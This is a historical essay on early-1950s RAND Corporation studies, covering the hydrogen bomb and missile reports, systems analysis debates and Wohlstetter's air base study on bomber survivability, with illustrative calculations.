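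A comparison of the two countries showed that the Soviet Union would gain more than the United States if both acquired hydrogen bombs. The United States could already cripple Soviet industry with atomic bombs, so hydrogen bombs would mainly make that more certain. The Soviet Union had fewer bombs, no bases near the United States and a larger economy to attack. Hydrogen bombs would make up for much of this, because even 50 of them, dropped with little skill, could stop American industry from mobilising for years. Hitch and Capron inferred that protecting SAC had become "of central importance", two years before Wohlstetter's team issued its report on air bases.

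The last part of the summary, on politics, argued that no political aim could justify a war that amounted to national suicide for both sides. If deterrence failed, governments might have to limit their aims as well as their weapons, and "total victory might become an obsolete concept".

A team from a single profession would probably have produced a different study. Physicists could have drawn the circles, but Hitch and Capron needed data on industry and population to show that even a careful attack on factories would kill millions. They reported this even though it made Hitch's own expertise in choosing industrial targets less useful. It is harder to say how much the calculations shaped the political argument, because Brodie had been writing about the atomic bomb's effect on war since 1945 and the political section consists largely of questions. The mixed team gave the Air Force a much fuller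 account of what the bomb would do, but that section still ends by urging the United States to develop the new weapons as fast as possible.

### Augenstein's missile report

Bruno Augenstein, a physical scientist in the Electronics Department, used similar data in his February 1954 report, which argued for long-range missiles despite their inaccuracy.

He began with the warhead. The new data suggested that hydrogen bombs would be more powerful and more compact than scientists had expected. A lighter warhead needs a smaller rocket to carry it the same distance, which made the missile easier to build. Greater power made accuracy less important. The distance at which a bomb's blast destroys a building grows roughly with the cube root of its yield, so a one-megaton warhead, with fifty times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb, could miss by nearly four times the distance and still do the same damage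 to its target. Engineers could therefore start on a missile before they had solved precise guidance.

The 1952 summary had already shown how much yield could make up for inaccuracy. RAND estimated that if half the bombs landed within 8,000 feet of a hard target, meaning one that resists blast well, a 150-kiloton bomb would have a 5 percent chance of destroying it and a 25-megaton bomb an 80 percent chance. Hitch and Capron put the chance for a one-megaton bomb at only 19 percent. The argument for an inaccurate missile was therefore much stronger for large, soft targets such as cities than for protected military ones.

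The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, fifteen months before Augenstein finished his report. Hounshell writes that the report came before the test, but he may have meant the test of a bomb light enough to deliver.

The report drew on work on re-entry, guidance, rockets and reconnaissance, and Augenstein credited Carl Gazley, William Frye and others with essential supporting research. It needed people from different technical fields and an electronics department with access to nuclear data, but not an economist or a political scientist. The case supports the claim that cooperation between departments mattered, but gives little reason to hire social scientists.

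RAND's contribution is also hard to isolate. The Teapot Committee, which von Neumann chaired, was reviewing missile programmes for the Secretary of Defense at the same time and soon made recommendations that matched RAND's. Augenstein presents the two reports together as the reason the Air Force started its missile programme. But RAND had briefed the committee in 1953, and von Neumann was also advising RAND, so the committee's agreement was not an independent check. The agreement also suggests that other well-informed scientists might have reached the same conclusion without Augenstein.

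### Secrecy and a shared outlook

Both studies depended on nuclear secrets, and the secrecy also divided the staff. After the Korean War began in 1950 and the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency in charge of nuclear weapons, became the main funder of RAND's Nuclear Physics Department. Its security rules eventually isolated the physicists from the rest of the staff, behind what colleagues called a "glass curtain" that nobody could pass without a special clearance. Marshall had one because he worked on targeting, and in late 1951 his friend Kahn told him that scientists were close to a workable hydrogen bomb. An economist without the clearance could not have joined that conversation, even if he had something useful to add.

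Speier's social science department had its offices in Washington, while most of RAND was in Santa Monica, and Schutte says its members could not take part in many of the major studies. The distance worsened their disagreements with the rest of RAND over method and left lasting distrust. Marshall spent most of 1949 in Washington and got to know the main organisation only on a month-long visit. He moved to California the next year because Hitch invited him to work on Soviet economic targets. The budget table can therefore make RAND look more interdisciplinary than it was, since the social science department received 11 percent of the money but often had no part in the largest projects.

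Many of the staff also came from the same places. Williams, Helmer and Paxson had worked together during the war. Goldhamer, Marshall and the Soviet specialist Nathan Leites all came from the University of Chicago. RAND also had close ties to the university's Cowles Commission, an economics research group where Marshall and Arrow had worked. Nearly all the researchers were men. According to American Heritage, they worked isolated from the outside world and came to regard the "RAND way" as the only legitimate way to think about the bomb.

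They shared a view of the Soviet Union as well. Prasad and Schneider quote the writer Alex Abella, who says that RAND gave recruits no ideological test because none was needed. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), Leites used the writings of Lenin and Stalin to work out the rules he thought Soviet leaders followed. One was that the Party must do whatever would maximise its power. After four years of research on RAND, Hounshell had yet to meet a researcher from the 1950s who did not praise Leites and the book. RAND's researchers readily attacked each other's drafts and argued about what to do, and some even debated the merits of a preventive war in 1949 and 1950, but few seem to have questioned whether Soviet leaders were as aggressive as Leites described. Doubters had reason to be careful. When Bellman had trouble keeping his security clearance in the 1950s, some of his colleagues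 shunned him, though it is unclear whether they suspected him of being a communist or resented him for giving the FBI names.

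## Systems analysis and the choice of what to measure

RAND's researchers disagreed far more openly about method than about the Soviet Union. They often argued about systems analysis, which its early supporters hoped to turn into a complete science of warfare. By 1954 some RAND economists were warning that systems analysis could do more harm than good, and that analysts were too casual about choosing what to measure.

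### From operations research to systems analysis

Wartime operations research dealt with forces that already existed. *An Appreciation of Systems Analysis* (Hitch, 1955) gives the example of choosing a formation for bombers attacking targets deep in Germany. The aircraft, bombs, targets and German defences were fixed. An analyst had at most sixteen cases to compare, and the obvious criterion was to lose as few aircraft as possible for a given amount of destruction.

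Hitch saw no sharp distinction between wartime analysis and systems analysis, which applied the same approach to forces two to fifteen years in the future. Over that period, almost everything the wartime analyst took as fixed could change. Ten variables with two possible values each give more than a thousand cases, and ten with four values give more than a million.

He lists five elements that the two methods share, and his discussion of uncertainty adds a sixth step, testing the assumptions. One of his examples, how to get American bombers to targets deep in the Soviet Union, shows how the steps fit together:

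1. State the objective, such as destroying a given set of targets.
2. List the alternatives. The Air Force could fly medium bombers from overseas bases, build very large bombers that flew from the United States, or refuel smaller ones in the air.
3. Work out what each alternative costs, including tankers, bases and crews.
4. Build a model, a set of equations or logical rules that links the forces, their costs, the enemy's defences and the results.
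5. Choose a criterion, the quantity that ranks the alternatives, such as targets destroyed for a fixed budget.
6. Change the doubtful assumptions and see whether the ranking survives.

When RAND compared these alternatives, Hitch reports, some came out two to five times better than rivals that had enthusiastic supporters.

Testing the assumptions matters because a long-range study rests on many guesses. If an analyst makes ten independent guesses, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. Hitch thought relying on a single set of best guesses could be disastrous.

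The tests often show that different systems are best in different futures. For example, a hypothetical risky bomber force would destroy 100 targets if allies lent their bases but only 10 if they refused, while a safe force would destroy 60 with the bases and 50 without them. If there is a 70 percent chance of getting the bases, the risky force destroys 73 targets on average and the safe one 57. An analyst would pick the risky force if ranking by the average, but the safe one if ranking by the worst outcome.

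Hitch thought that relying on averages could lead to reckless choices. Game theory suggested planning for the worst case against an intelligent enemy, but he considered this too cautious against an opponent who makes mistakes. He knew of no satisfactory general rule. He advised looking for a design that did fairly well in every case, such as a force that normally used overseas bases but could refuel in the air without them. If none existed, the analyst could at least tell the Air Force what insurance against the bad case would cost.

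### Paxson's bomber study

Paxson's team wanted to find the best way for the Air Force to bomb the Soviet Union, and they compared 400,000 combinations. Even a study of that size has to treat most factors as fixed. By Hitch's arithmetic, just ten variables with four values each would have given more than a million combinations.

According to Hounshell, the team assumed the campaign would be a single strike and looked for the most damage at the lowest dollar cost. Both choices favoured cheap aircraft, since there is little reason to pay for a bomber that can survive to fly again if only one strike is planned. The team recommended a huge fleet of inexpensive, mass-produced bombers much like those of the Second World War. Air Force officers, nearly all of them pilots, had wanted a bomber that far outperformed existing ones.

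The pilots' dislike is weak evidence against the study, because they might well have disliked old-fashioned aircraft even if the analysis had been right. A more serious problem is that the team ignored how little fissile material (uranium or plutonium) the United States had for making atomic bombs, without which a huge fleet of bombers would be of little use.

Hounshell takes his account from David Jardini's dissertation on RAND and from Kaplan's book, and does not explain why the team left out the stockpile. Secrecy may have contributed. He notes that the AEC restricted RAND's access to atomic data in its early years.

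### The specification problem

RAND's researchers called the underlying difficulty the specification problem. They had to decide what an analysis was optimising, what it should optimise, and whether anyone could find an optimum for something as large and uncertain as a nuclear war.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the answer. Suppose the Air Force has $100 million. It can buy 100 cheap bombers at $1 million each, each with a 30 percent chance of reaching the target, or 20 costly ones at $5 million each, each with an 80 percent chance. Each aircraft carries one bomb and flies once. The cheap force averages 30 hits and the costly force 16, so the cheap force does nearly twice as much damage per dollar.

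If the country has only 20 bombs, 80 of the cheap bombers have nothing to drop, and the other 20 score 6 hits. The costly force still scores 16.

| Bombs available | Hits by the cheap force | Hits by the costly force |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 16 |
| 50 | 15 | 16 |
| 60 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 30 | 16 |

The cheap force is better only if the country has at least 54 bombs. With 20, the empty bombers might still be useful as decoys, but the two forces would be equal only if the decoys raised each armed bomber's chance of getting through from 30 to 80 percent. A faster computer or a more detailed model of the air battle would not have revealed the mistake of ignoring the stockpile, because the mistake was not in the arithmetic.

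Damage per dollar could still be a workable criterion in this example if the analyst charged each force for the bombs it used. If a bomb is worth $1.4 million, a cheap bomber and its bomb cost $2.4 million and a costly bomber and its bomb cost $6.4 million, and both come to $8 million per hit. If a bomb is worth more than that, the costly bomber is the better buy. But the right price was hard to find, because nobody sold atomic bombs on a market and the value of one depended on what else the country could do with it.

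### The Air Defense Study and the turn to narrower problems

RAND tried again in July 1950, when it assigned a large technical group under Barlow to study the air defence of the United States. The group's report, *Air Defense Study* (1951), covered 1953 to 1960. The group found that it could not settle even a narrow design question in isolation. To recommend how far an interceptor, a fighter that attacks bombers, should be able to fly, it needed to know what extra range cost, where the targets were, how the enemy might approach and how far away radar could detect aircraft. It ended up making one calculation for the whole problem.

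RAND's analysts ranked weapons by the cost of protecting a given number of American targets from a full-scale atomic attack. They counted the whole cost, including salaries and living quarters for the people who operated each weapon. Some of the results were surprising. For example, changing an interceptor's combat radius from 150 to 350 miles made little difference to its effectiveness.

Hitch describes another result from a RAND defence study, probably this one. Certain interceptors carried enough armament for a 50 percent chance of shooting down a bomber they had intercepted, which officers who remembered the Second World War considered excellent. But getting a fighter into position cost so much that even lavish spending on armament would hardly change the total cost. Heavier armament would raise the force's killing power by nearly half, while the extra weight would reduce the aircraft's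 performance by about 5 percent. Hitch admitted that this didn't really need a systems analysis and was sure some officers had already worked it out in their heads, but the Air Force did not change its doctrine until RAND presented the study.

Barlow's team were frank about the limits of their work. They thought a comparison of very different weapons meant nothing unless one was at least three to five times better than the other. They admitted spending much effort on questions that turned out to be unimportant. A note issued with the report said that the cost figures came mostly from manufacturers' bids, which had usually proved too low.

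One omission looks more serious in hindsight. By 1951, the RAND team had listed SAC's airfields, bombers and depots among the likely targets, and they understood that an enemy might attack them to prevent an American counterattack. But they had trouble finding a good measure of the damage, so they gave these targets no separate weight in their main calculation, either when comparing weapons or when working out how much protection a given budget would buy.

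Hounshell, who judges the project a failure, quotes an internal letter saying that RAND should now look for component problems with large payoffs, and that "no further broad systems analysis in this field should be contemplated". His footnote dates the letter to January 1950, before the study had begun, so the date is probably wrong. RAND turned to narrower questions, such as the value of missiles compared with bombers and where to base the bombers. The air base study became the best-known success of this kind.

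The air defence team thought that the uncertainties did little harm to their component studies, but that confidence should fall as the questions got broader. Their judgement is milder than Hounshell's, as one would expect from the people who did the work, but Wohlstetter and colleagues gave it some outside support when they acknowledged that many components of RAND's air defence work had been useful in their study of bases. Hounshell's verdict is fair to the search for a general theory, but it doesn't apply to everything the team found.

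The Air Force kept funding RAND through both disappointments. A sponsor that bought studies one at a time might have stopped after Paxson's, before RAND had learned to choose smaller problems. This is some evidence that open-ended funding helped, although the Korean War also made military money much easier to get.

### What RAND's economists concluded

The economists thought analysts had paid too little attention to criteria. In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that analysts usually took the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and compromised among the results. He warned that unless they learned to choose better, their calculations might prove "worse than useless" to clients.

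His colleague Roland McKean made the same point with a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car. The policeman judged his progress by how fast the gap was closing. When the driver suddenly accelerated, the policeman concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

In the same lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) explained why no analysis can find the best possible policy. An analyst can compare only a few of the alternatives and allow for only a few of the events outside the decision-maker's control. And the criterion is always a substitute for what people really want. A firm wants profits, for example, but its analysts may have to settle for finding the cheapest way to deliver parts within 48 hours. McKean thought some partial analyses might lead to worse choices than flipping coins.

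He used the term sub-optimisation for choices made below the top of an organisation. Departments have to make such choices because no one at the top can consider everything at once, but a department can do better by its own test while the organisation as a whole does worse. Paxson's study can be seen as an example. The Air Force bought the bombers but the AEC was in charge of the bombs, so a fleet that looked efficient to the Air Force could be wasteful for the country.

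RAND's turn to narrower problems did not remove this danger, since solving a narrow problem is also sub-optimisation. Hitch thought the skill was in choosing problems that an analyst could safely separate from the rest. If the Air Force had already decided to keep some bombers in the United States, analysts could reasonably compare larger bombers with air refuelling, because the choice had little effect on other forces or on foreign policy. But overseas bases had political value and affected the rest of the Air Force, so an analysis of SAC's operations could cover only part of the choice between American and overseas bases. Hitch wrote this a year after the air base study, and it applies to that study as well.

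*A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* (1952), an internal paper, asked what the targets in RAND's bomber studies were for and called them a "heterogeneous assortment". Its author, who was working on bomber bases with Harry Rowen, was probably Wohlstetter. The paper showed how strongly costs depended on the target list. B-47 bombers flying from the United States could reach 93 of 100 industrial aiming points, but some of these required as many as five refuellings in the air. Leaving out 23 of the 66 places on the list would make the campaign far cheaper.

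Whether that was a saving or a mistake depended on the purpose of the attack. SAC might want to destroy the Soviet bomber force, slow an advance into Western Europe, wear down Soviet industry in a long war, or break morale, and each aim called for different targets. The author thought analysts should settle such questions before trying to quantify each target's value.

In the summary of *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* (1954), the economists Armen Alchian and Reuben Kessel warned that systems analyses could do more harm than good in decisions about aircraft unless the environment in which people used them changed. This fits the argument of Klein and his colleagues that weapons development was too unpredictable to plan in detail. If nobody can foresee how well an aircraft will perform, ranking aircraft precisely before they are built may lead the Air Force to cancel the wrong one.

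Hitch conceded in 1955 that after eight years of work on criteria, RAND had learned several to avoid but few positive rules. He also granted that, judging by results, the case for analysis of broad problems was "comparatively unproved". He defended systems analysis mainly on the grounds that the alternatives were worse. A broad military problem involves several technologies, operations on both sides, economics and politics, and nobody is an expert in all of them. A systems analysis at least gives the specialists a framework for combining what they know. This is also an argument for RAND's mixed staff, though it assumes that somebody can design the framework well.

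Later writers at RAND claimed less for the method and paid more attention to the question an analyst started from. *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that the question mattered more than the model and that no optimisation could be complete. Hitch and McKean set out their economic approach at book length in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age* (1960). In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), Hitch argued that analysts should help to clarify objectives as well as compare ways of reaching them. The aim stated in Fisher's *The Analytical Bases of Systems Analysis* (1966) was much smaller and more realistic than a science of warfare. Analysis was meant to sharpen the decision-maker's judgement, largely by showing which assumptions the results depended on.

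### Does the method hide value judgements?

Critics outside RAND objected that the numbers made political choices look technical. A passage in *Difference between operations research and systems analysis* (2020), a post on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, argues that the objectives of a systems analysis conflict and often have no common unit, yet people feel a strong impulse to make everything exact. In 1966, after the method had spread through the Pentagon, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky worried that economics was taking over from politics. He did not blame only the economists, suggesting that efficiency may have won because its prophets "could so easily conquer" (quoted at the start of a chapter in Lofgren's *History of Thought in Defense Acquisitions*, 2017).

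The bomber example shows how a criterion can hide a value judgement. With plenty of bombs, the cheap force scores 30 hits and the costly force 16. But if the enemy shoots down every bomber that fails to get through, the cheap force loses 70 crews and the costly force 4. Someone has to decide whether 14 more hits are worth losing 66 more crews. An analyst who ranks the forces by damage per dollar has made that decision without mentioning it, and a general who sees only the ranking may not know about it.

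Hitch replied that generals and politicians face the same conflicts whether or not they use analysis. A clever speaker can hide a disagreement about aims in a speech just as an analyst can hide one in a calculation, and a clever opponent can expose either. A written criterion also gives critics something definite to attack. When officials disagreed about what they wanted, Hitch thought analysts should give conditional advice, recommending one system if the air force was meant to do A and another if it was meant to do B.

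In the *Air Defense Study*, Barlow's team had to compare guided missiles, which are used up when fired, with interceptors, which may survive and fight again. They assumed that the country would still need a defence after the first campaign, so for every missile they added the cost of a second one to hold in reserve. This made missiles look much more expensive. The team explained the assumption and gave their reasons, so a reader who expected a short war could take out the reserve and recalculate.

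The same report lists the value of human life compared with equipment among the "intangibles" that the team could not express in numbers. The team asked readers to bear these in mind. That was honest, but such advice is easy to forget when looking at a chart of how many industrial targets each weapon would save for $1 billion a year. The comparison that readers were most likely to remember left out the value of human life.

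Hitch's reply therefore depends on who reads the analysis and how closely. A critic needs to see the assumptions as well as the ranking, and to have the skill and time to change those assumptions and recalculate the result. In 1951 a critic of Barlow's figures also needed a security clearance.

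## The air base study and forces that survive a first strike

Wohlstetter and colleagues compared ways of basing the bombers that the Air Force expected to have from 1956 to 1961. Their criterion was much like Paxson's, the cost of destroying a set of Soviet industrial targets. But they assumed that Soviet aircraft would be bombing the American bases during the same campaign, and this changed which basing system looked best. Only four people wrote the report, which they issued in April 1954, with advice from colleagues such as Barlow and Marshall.

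### The Air Force's plan and the alternatives

About 1,600 of these aircraft would be B-47s, medium jet bombers that could fly to a target 1,750 nautical miles (about 2,000 ordinary miles) away and return without refuelling. The bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from the main Soviet industrial targets, so a B-47 needed either a closer base or fuel along the way.

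The Air Force had planned to fight from closer bases overseas. In peacetime about three-quarters of the medium bombers would be at some 30 airfields in the United States, and the rest would rotate abroad. Once war began, nearly all the combat-ready wings would fly to about 70 overseas bases. They would spend several days there before their first strike and return between strikes. The heavy bombers would keep their home bases and stop abroad mainly to refuel and rest their crews.

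The team compared this plan with four other systems:

- Advanced overseas bases. The bombers would operate in wartime from bases near the Soviet Union, with stronger defences than the Air Force had planned.
- Intermediate overseas bases. The bombers would operate from bases abroad but farther back.
- Air refuelling. The bombers would fly from the United States and back, and tankers would meet them on the way.
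- Ground refuelling. The bombers would operate from the United States and land briefly at overseas bases to take on fuel, with some help from tankers.

All four used the same bombers and the same kind of peacetime bases at home, so differences in the results came from the wartime bases, the tankers and the defences.

### Four distances

The team organised its analysis around the distances from a base to four places: the targets, the best points for entering Soviet air defences, the sources of supply in the United States, and the airfields from which Soviet aircraft could attack the base.

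The distance to the targets was a reason to base bombers close to the Soviet Union. Tankers could extend a bomber's reach, but longer missions needed more tankers, so costs rose in steps. Compared with a B-47 force with a radius of 1,750 nautical miles, a force with a radius of 3,600 miles cost three times as much, one with 4,200 miles five times, and one with 5,200 miles ten times. Storing fuel at an overseas airfield was far cheaper. A well-equipped refuelling base added about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a B-47 wing, not counting the costs of defence and bomb damage.

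Soviet air defences also gave the Air Force a reason to use overseas bases, preferably on several sides of the Soviet Union. Bombers flying directly from the United States would arrive from the north, where the Soviets could concentrate their day fighters. Bombers from the south could cross more of the country in darkness, and the team expected Soviet night fighters to be fewer and much less effective. A threat from several directions would also force the defenders to spread out.

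Supply costs favored keeping bombers at home, since operating a wing from an overseas base raised its peacetime cost by more than half. The exact location of the overseas base mattered less, because even a surface journey of 10,000 miles added only moderately to the cost of transport and stocks. The Arctic was an exception, because building a base there could cost five times as much as elsewhere.

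Distance from Soviet airfields was a much stronger reason to keep the bombers at home. Soviet light bombers could reach a third of the planned overseas operating bases, and medium bombers could reach all of them. About five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A single 40-kiloton bomb, twice as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, would destroy or seriously damage at least 80 percent of the exposed aircraft, buildings and people on most bases.

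### From cost to vulnerability

If the team had considered only the first three distances, it would have mainly compared the cost of tankers with the cost of overseas supply. The threat of Soviet attacks meant it also had to consider how many bombers would survive, because a bomber destroyed on the ground cost as much as any other but could not strike a target. For example, the team tested stronger defences for the overseas bases and found that they raised the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. The defences would have seemed worthwhile only to a planner who counted surviving bombers.

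RAND's cost analysts had already estimated the cost of protecting a wing of B-36 heavy bombers by spreading it out, in *The Cost of Decreasing Vulnerability of Air Bases by Dispersal* (1952). Wohlstetter's team included protection in a calculation of a whole campaign, along with tankers, losses in the air and targets destroyed.

Moving the bases only part of the way back was a poor compromise. Bombers at intermediate bases had to make long, expensive flights and were still exposed, since a single enemy bomber could destroy parked aircraft with an atomic bomb. The risk fell sharply only when the bombers were based well inside the American radar network, where they might have enough warning to take off before an attack arrived.

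The team proposed separating two jobs that a base normally does together, housing bombers and refuelling them. Bombers would be kept in the United States, because they spend most of their time on the ground. Fuel would be stored abroad, because it is expensive to carry through the air. A bomber would stop at a refuelling base near enemy territory for only two or three hours, at irregular times, so the base would usually have no bombers on it if the Soviets attacked.

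### What the campaigns showed

The team then simulated campaigns in which the Soviet Union struck first and each side bombed the other. In the light attack, the Soviets attacked SAC with 30 atomic bombs and 200 Tu-4s, their standard long-range propeller bomber. The moderate attack used 120 bombs and 400 Tu-4s, and the heavy one used 240 bombs and 500 Tu-4s, with help from light bombers. The costs below cover three years of new spending.

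| Result | Air refuelling | Ground refuelling | Advanced overseas bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under light attack | $36.0 billion | $18.3 billion | $28.4 billion |
| Cost under moderate attack | $41.8 billion | $22.3 billion | $42.5 billion |
| Cost under heavy attack | $59.6 billion | $30.2 billion | $59.8 billion |
| B-47s needed to replace ground losses, moderate attack | 256 | 395 | 1,500 |
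| Targets destroyed for $40 billion, moderate attack | 88 | 501 | 165 |

Under moderate attack, intermediate bases around the edge of the Soviet Union cost $50.2 billion, and bases in Labrador and Newfoundland cost $73.6 billion.

With a fixed budget of $40 billion, the Air Force could buy almost the same number of B-47s for the advanced overseas bases (3,767) as for ground refuelling (3,787). But the overseas system needed 1,950 of its bombers to replace losses on the ground and 817 to replace losses in the air, which left only 1,000 in the operating force. Ground refuelling left 3,137 for operations. These bombers could also overwhelm the Soviet defences by arriving in large numbers, so they would destroy three times as many targets.

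The system that relied on air refuelling lost the fewest bombers on the ground, but its tankers used up so much of the budget that the force could do little damage. The team did not choose it because bomber survival was only part of what they were comparing, which was how much each system could destroy after an attack for a given amount of money.

The recommended system also needed protection. The team wanted many more refuelling bases than the traffic required, separate and sheltered fuel supplies, and dummy B-47s to draw Soviet bombs. It estimated that toughening a base would cost about $10 million. The Soviets would need about 300 very powerful bombs to have an 80 percent chance of disabling 35 out of 60 such bases by cratering their runways.

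The home bases were also at risk. An attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers in the United States if it came by surprise, but under 20 percent with adequate warning. The team proposed sending SAC's aircraft up automatically whenever radar showed an unusual pattern of unidentified planes. It suggested setting the threshold low enough to cause two or three evacuations a year, which would also serve as practice.

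### The arithmetic of survival

An example with invented numbers shows why the team relied on warning and short stops rather than more bases. Suppose a country has 100 bombers on 5 bases, its enemy has 10 bombs, and each bomb has an 80 percent chance of destroying the base it is aimed at. The enemy can aim two bombs at each base. A base survives only if both bombs fail, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. On average, 4 of the 100 bombers survive.

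If the same bombers are spread over 25 bases, four to a base, the enemy can attack only 10 bases. On average, two of those survive along with the 15 that were not attacked, leaving 17 bases and 68 bombers. The country has 17 times as many surviving bombers with the same fleet, but it must pay for another 20 bases.

The averages understate the difference. With 5 bases, there is about an 82 percent chance (0.96 to the fifth power) that all are destroyed and no bombers survive. With 25 bases, at least 60 bombers survive even in the worst case.

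But the enemy can build more bombs. If it has 50, it can aim two at each of the 25 bases, and the average number of survivors falls back to 4. Suppose instead that the country stays on 5 bases but gets enough warning for 80 of its bombers to leave before the bombs arrive:

| Bombers' situation | Average survivors, 10 bombs | Average survivors, 50 bombs |
|---|---|---|
| On 5 bases, no warning | 4 | almost 0 |
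| On 25 bases, no warning | 68 | 4 |
| On 5 bases, 80 leave in time | 81 | 80 |

Adding bases helps only until the enemy has enough bombs to hit them all, while an aircraft that has already left is safe no matter how many bombs hit the runway. Wohlstetter and his colleagues gave this as their main reason for preferring evacuation at home and brief stops abroad to many permanent overseas bases. However, the example makes evacuation look easier than it was, because it assumes that the warning arrives and that the crews act on it.

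### The briefings and what the Air Force adopted

The Air Force heard these conclusions well before the full report appeared in April 1954. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the research began in the summer of 1951, and RAND sped it up in 1952 at the request of General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff. The team completed this phase in 1953. RAND issued a shorter report and briefed officers throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. An Air Staff committee produced its own Top Secret analysis of the study, dated 1 September 1953.

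By then the plan that the team criticised was out of date. The team called it the "formerly programmed" system and acknowledged that the Air Force had been revising it since early 1954. The Air Force now seemed to intend to operate some medium-bomber wings from the United States, with stops overseas for fuel. It had already chosen overseas sites in most of the regions that a refuelling system would need.

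This supports the criticism that SAC was already changing and that RAND has received too much credit. The old plan already had the heavy bombers operating much as RAND recommended, so RAND did not invent the idea of staging through overseas bases. The study attributed the revisions to the growing Soviet stockpile, which the Air Force could see without RAND's help. But the revisions came after a year of briefings, and RAND's analysts had a reason to be modest, since officers would more easily accept a recommendation that looked like a small extension of what they were already doing. The sequence is consistent with RAND causing the change, hastening it or simply agreeing with it.

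Both reports suggest that the Air Force moved towards the system gradually, though neither gives a single date for its adoption. Under the old plan, a quarter of the medium bombers would have been on rotation at perhaps 14 overseas bases in 1956. RAND's list of the places that a Soviet surprise attack would need to hit that year included only four SAC targets overseas. RAND also expected most combat-ready medium bombers to land at a few bases on the way to the Soviet Union. This is close to ground refuelling, although RAND still described SAC as deploying overseas.

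SAC made less progress in getting its aircraft off the ground. In 1954 Wohlstetter's team had wanted a quick, automatic evacuation. Two years later RAND calculated that even with four hours' warning, no more than 12 percent of SAC's aircraft would take off ready for combat. Most of the others could escape, but they would then need fuel, crews and bombs from elsewhere.

The delay partly reflected a disagreement about how much warning SAC would get. RAND complained that war games, including some at the highest levels, had reassured officials because they used favourable assumptions about warning. In these games, Soviet bombers often flew straight at the strongest defences instead of going round them. SAC also had too few air and ground crews, and even a plan to keep a third of the force on alert might have overstretched its maintenance staff. Its slow response is therefore poor evidence that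 its commanders simply rejected RAND's advice. RAND also noted in 1956 that the Air Force was already carrying out some of its new recommendations.

### Missiles and the 1956 report

Evacuation works only with enough warning, and a ballistic missile gives very little. The 1954 report predicted that warning would deteriorate in the 1960s and said that a force facing such missiles would need another kind of defence. A separate 1954 RAND paper, D-2270, dealt with defending the force against missiles. The 1956 report set out a full programme for defending it against both missiles and aircraft.

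RAND looked for a defence that took advantage of the missiles' poor accuracy. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the missiles land. If a warhead destroys its target whenever it lands within a distance R, a standard formula gives the chance of success:

Chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

RAND expected early Soviet missiles to carry one-megaton warheads and have a CEP of about 5 nautical miles, meaning that half would land within that distance of the target. Such a warhead would damage unsheltered bombers from about 4.3 nautical miles away, so each missile that arrived would have a 40 percent chance of damaging them. If a concrete shelter reduced this distance to half a nautical mile, the chance would fall to 0.7 percent, and the Soviets would need almost 60 times as many missiles to do the same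 expected damage.

Shelters gave much less protection against bombers, which were far more accurate than early missiles. For a bomber with a CEP of 3,000 feet, about half a nautical mile, the same formula gives a 51 percent chance of destroying the sheltered aircraft. RAND therefore wanted shelters against missiles and evacuation against bombers.

An enemy could try to defeat this combination by using missiles and bombers together. Radioactive fallout from the missiles might keep crews in their shelters until the bombers arrived. RAND estimated that after an attack with 500 missiles, Soviet bombers could reach more than a third of SAC's bases before the aircraft there could leave, even with improved U.S. radar warning. Among other remedies, RAND proposed running a film of water over the pavements to wash the fallout away.

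The same reasoning applied to American missiles. RAND calculated that 24 Soviet missiles could destroy 80 percent of a planned force of 120 unsheltered missiles grouped in three complexes. If the Air Force sheltered all the vital parts to withstand 200 pounds per square inch of pressure, the Soviets would need at least 7,600.

The programme contained about fifty measures meant to give SAC earlier warning, speed up its response, and help the surviving aircraft regroup and strike back. They were also meant to ensure that a Soviet attack would have to be larger and easier to detect to succeed. RAND estimated the cost at $3.4 billion over six years, or about 5 percent of what the government planned to spend on SAC and its defence.

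To show why this was better than buying more aircraft, RAND tested both options against a joint attack by missiles and bombers. For $3.4 billion, the Air Force could instead have bought 90 more B-52s and 60 tankers. With no aircraft on alert, this larger force would have destroyed at most 8 percent of its targets, compared with 85 percent for the force with RAND's full programme. The targets were cities, whereas the 1954 campaigns had concentrated on industry. RAND explained that most Soviet bombers and missiles would already have left by the time SAC struck back, so the threat to destroy cities had to be the main deterrent.

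### Did RAND overstate the threat?

If the Soviet Union was weaker than RAND assumed, RAND's recommendations might have been unnecessary or too expensive. This criticism affects the two reports differently.

In the 1954 results, ground refuelling cost about half as much as advanced overseas bases under a moderate attack. Under the light attack, with a quarter as many bombs, it still cost only 64 percent as much. The team could therefore have been quite wrong about Soviet strength and still have recommended the right system, though it accepted that overseas operating bases would look better if the Soviet force were much weaker.

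The air base study exaggerated slightly when it described the recommended system as relatively unaffected by Soviet strength. The recommended system's cost rose by 65 percent between the light and heavy attacks. The cost of the overseas system more than doubled, but the cost of air refuelling also rose by only about 65 percent.

RAND's assumptions for 1956 were more elaborate. In the main attack it considered for that year, 148 Soviet bombers flew at night along routes that avoided most American radar. Many were on one-way missions, after which the crews would escape to Mexico or to waiting submarines. RAND allowed for breakdowns and navigational errors, and still found that the attack would destroy 95 percent of the American aircraft it targeted. To succeed, the Soviets would have needed to know the gaps in American radar very well and to have crews who could carry out a complicated plan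 on the first try.

RAND also tested a much simpler attack, in which 300 bombers took fairly direct routes. In that test, only 37 percent of SAC's force got away, and hardly any of those aircraft were ready for combat. SAC was vulnerable even without a brilliant Soviet plan, although the most alarming figures depended on one.

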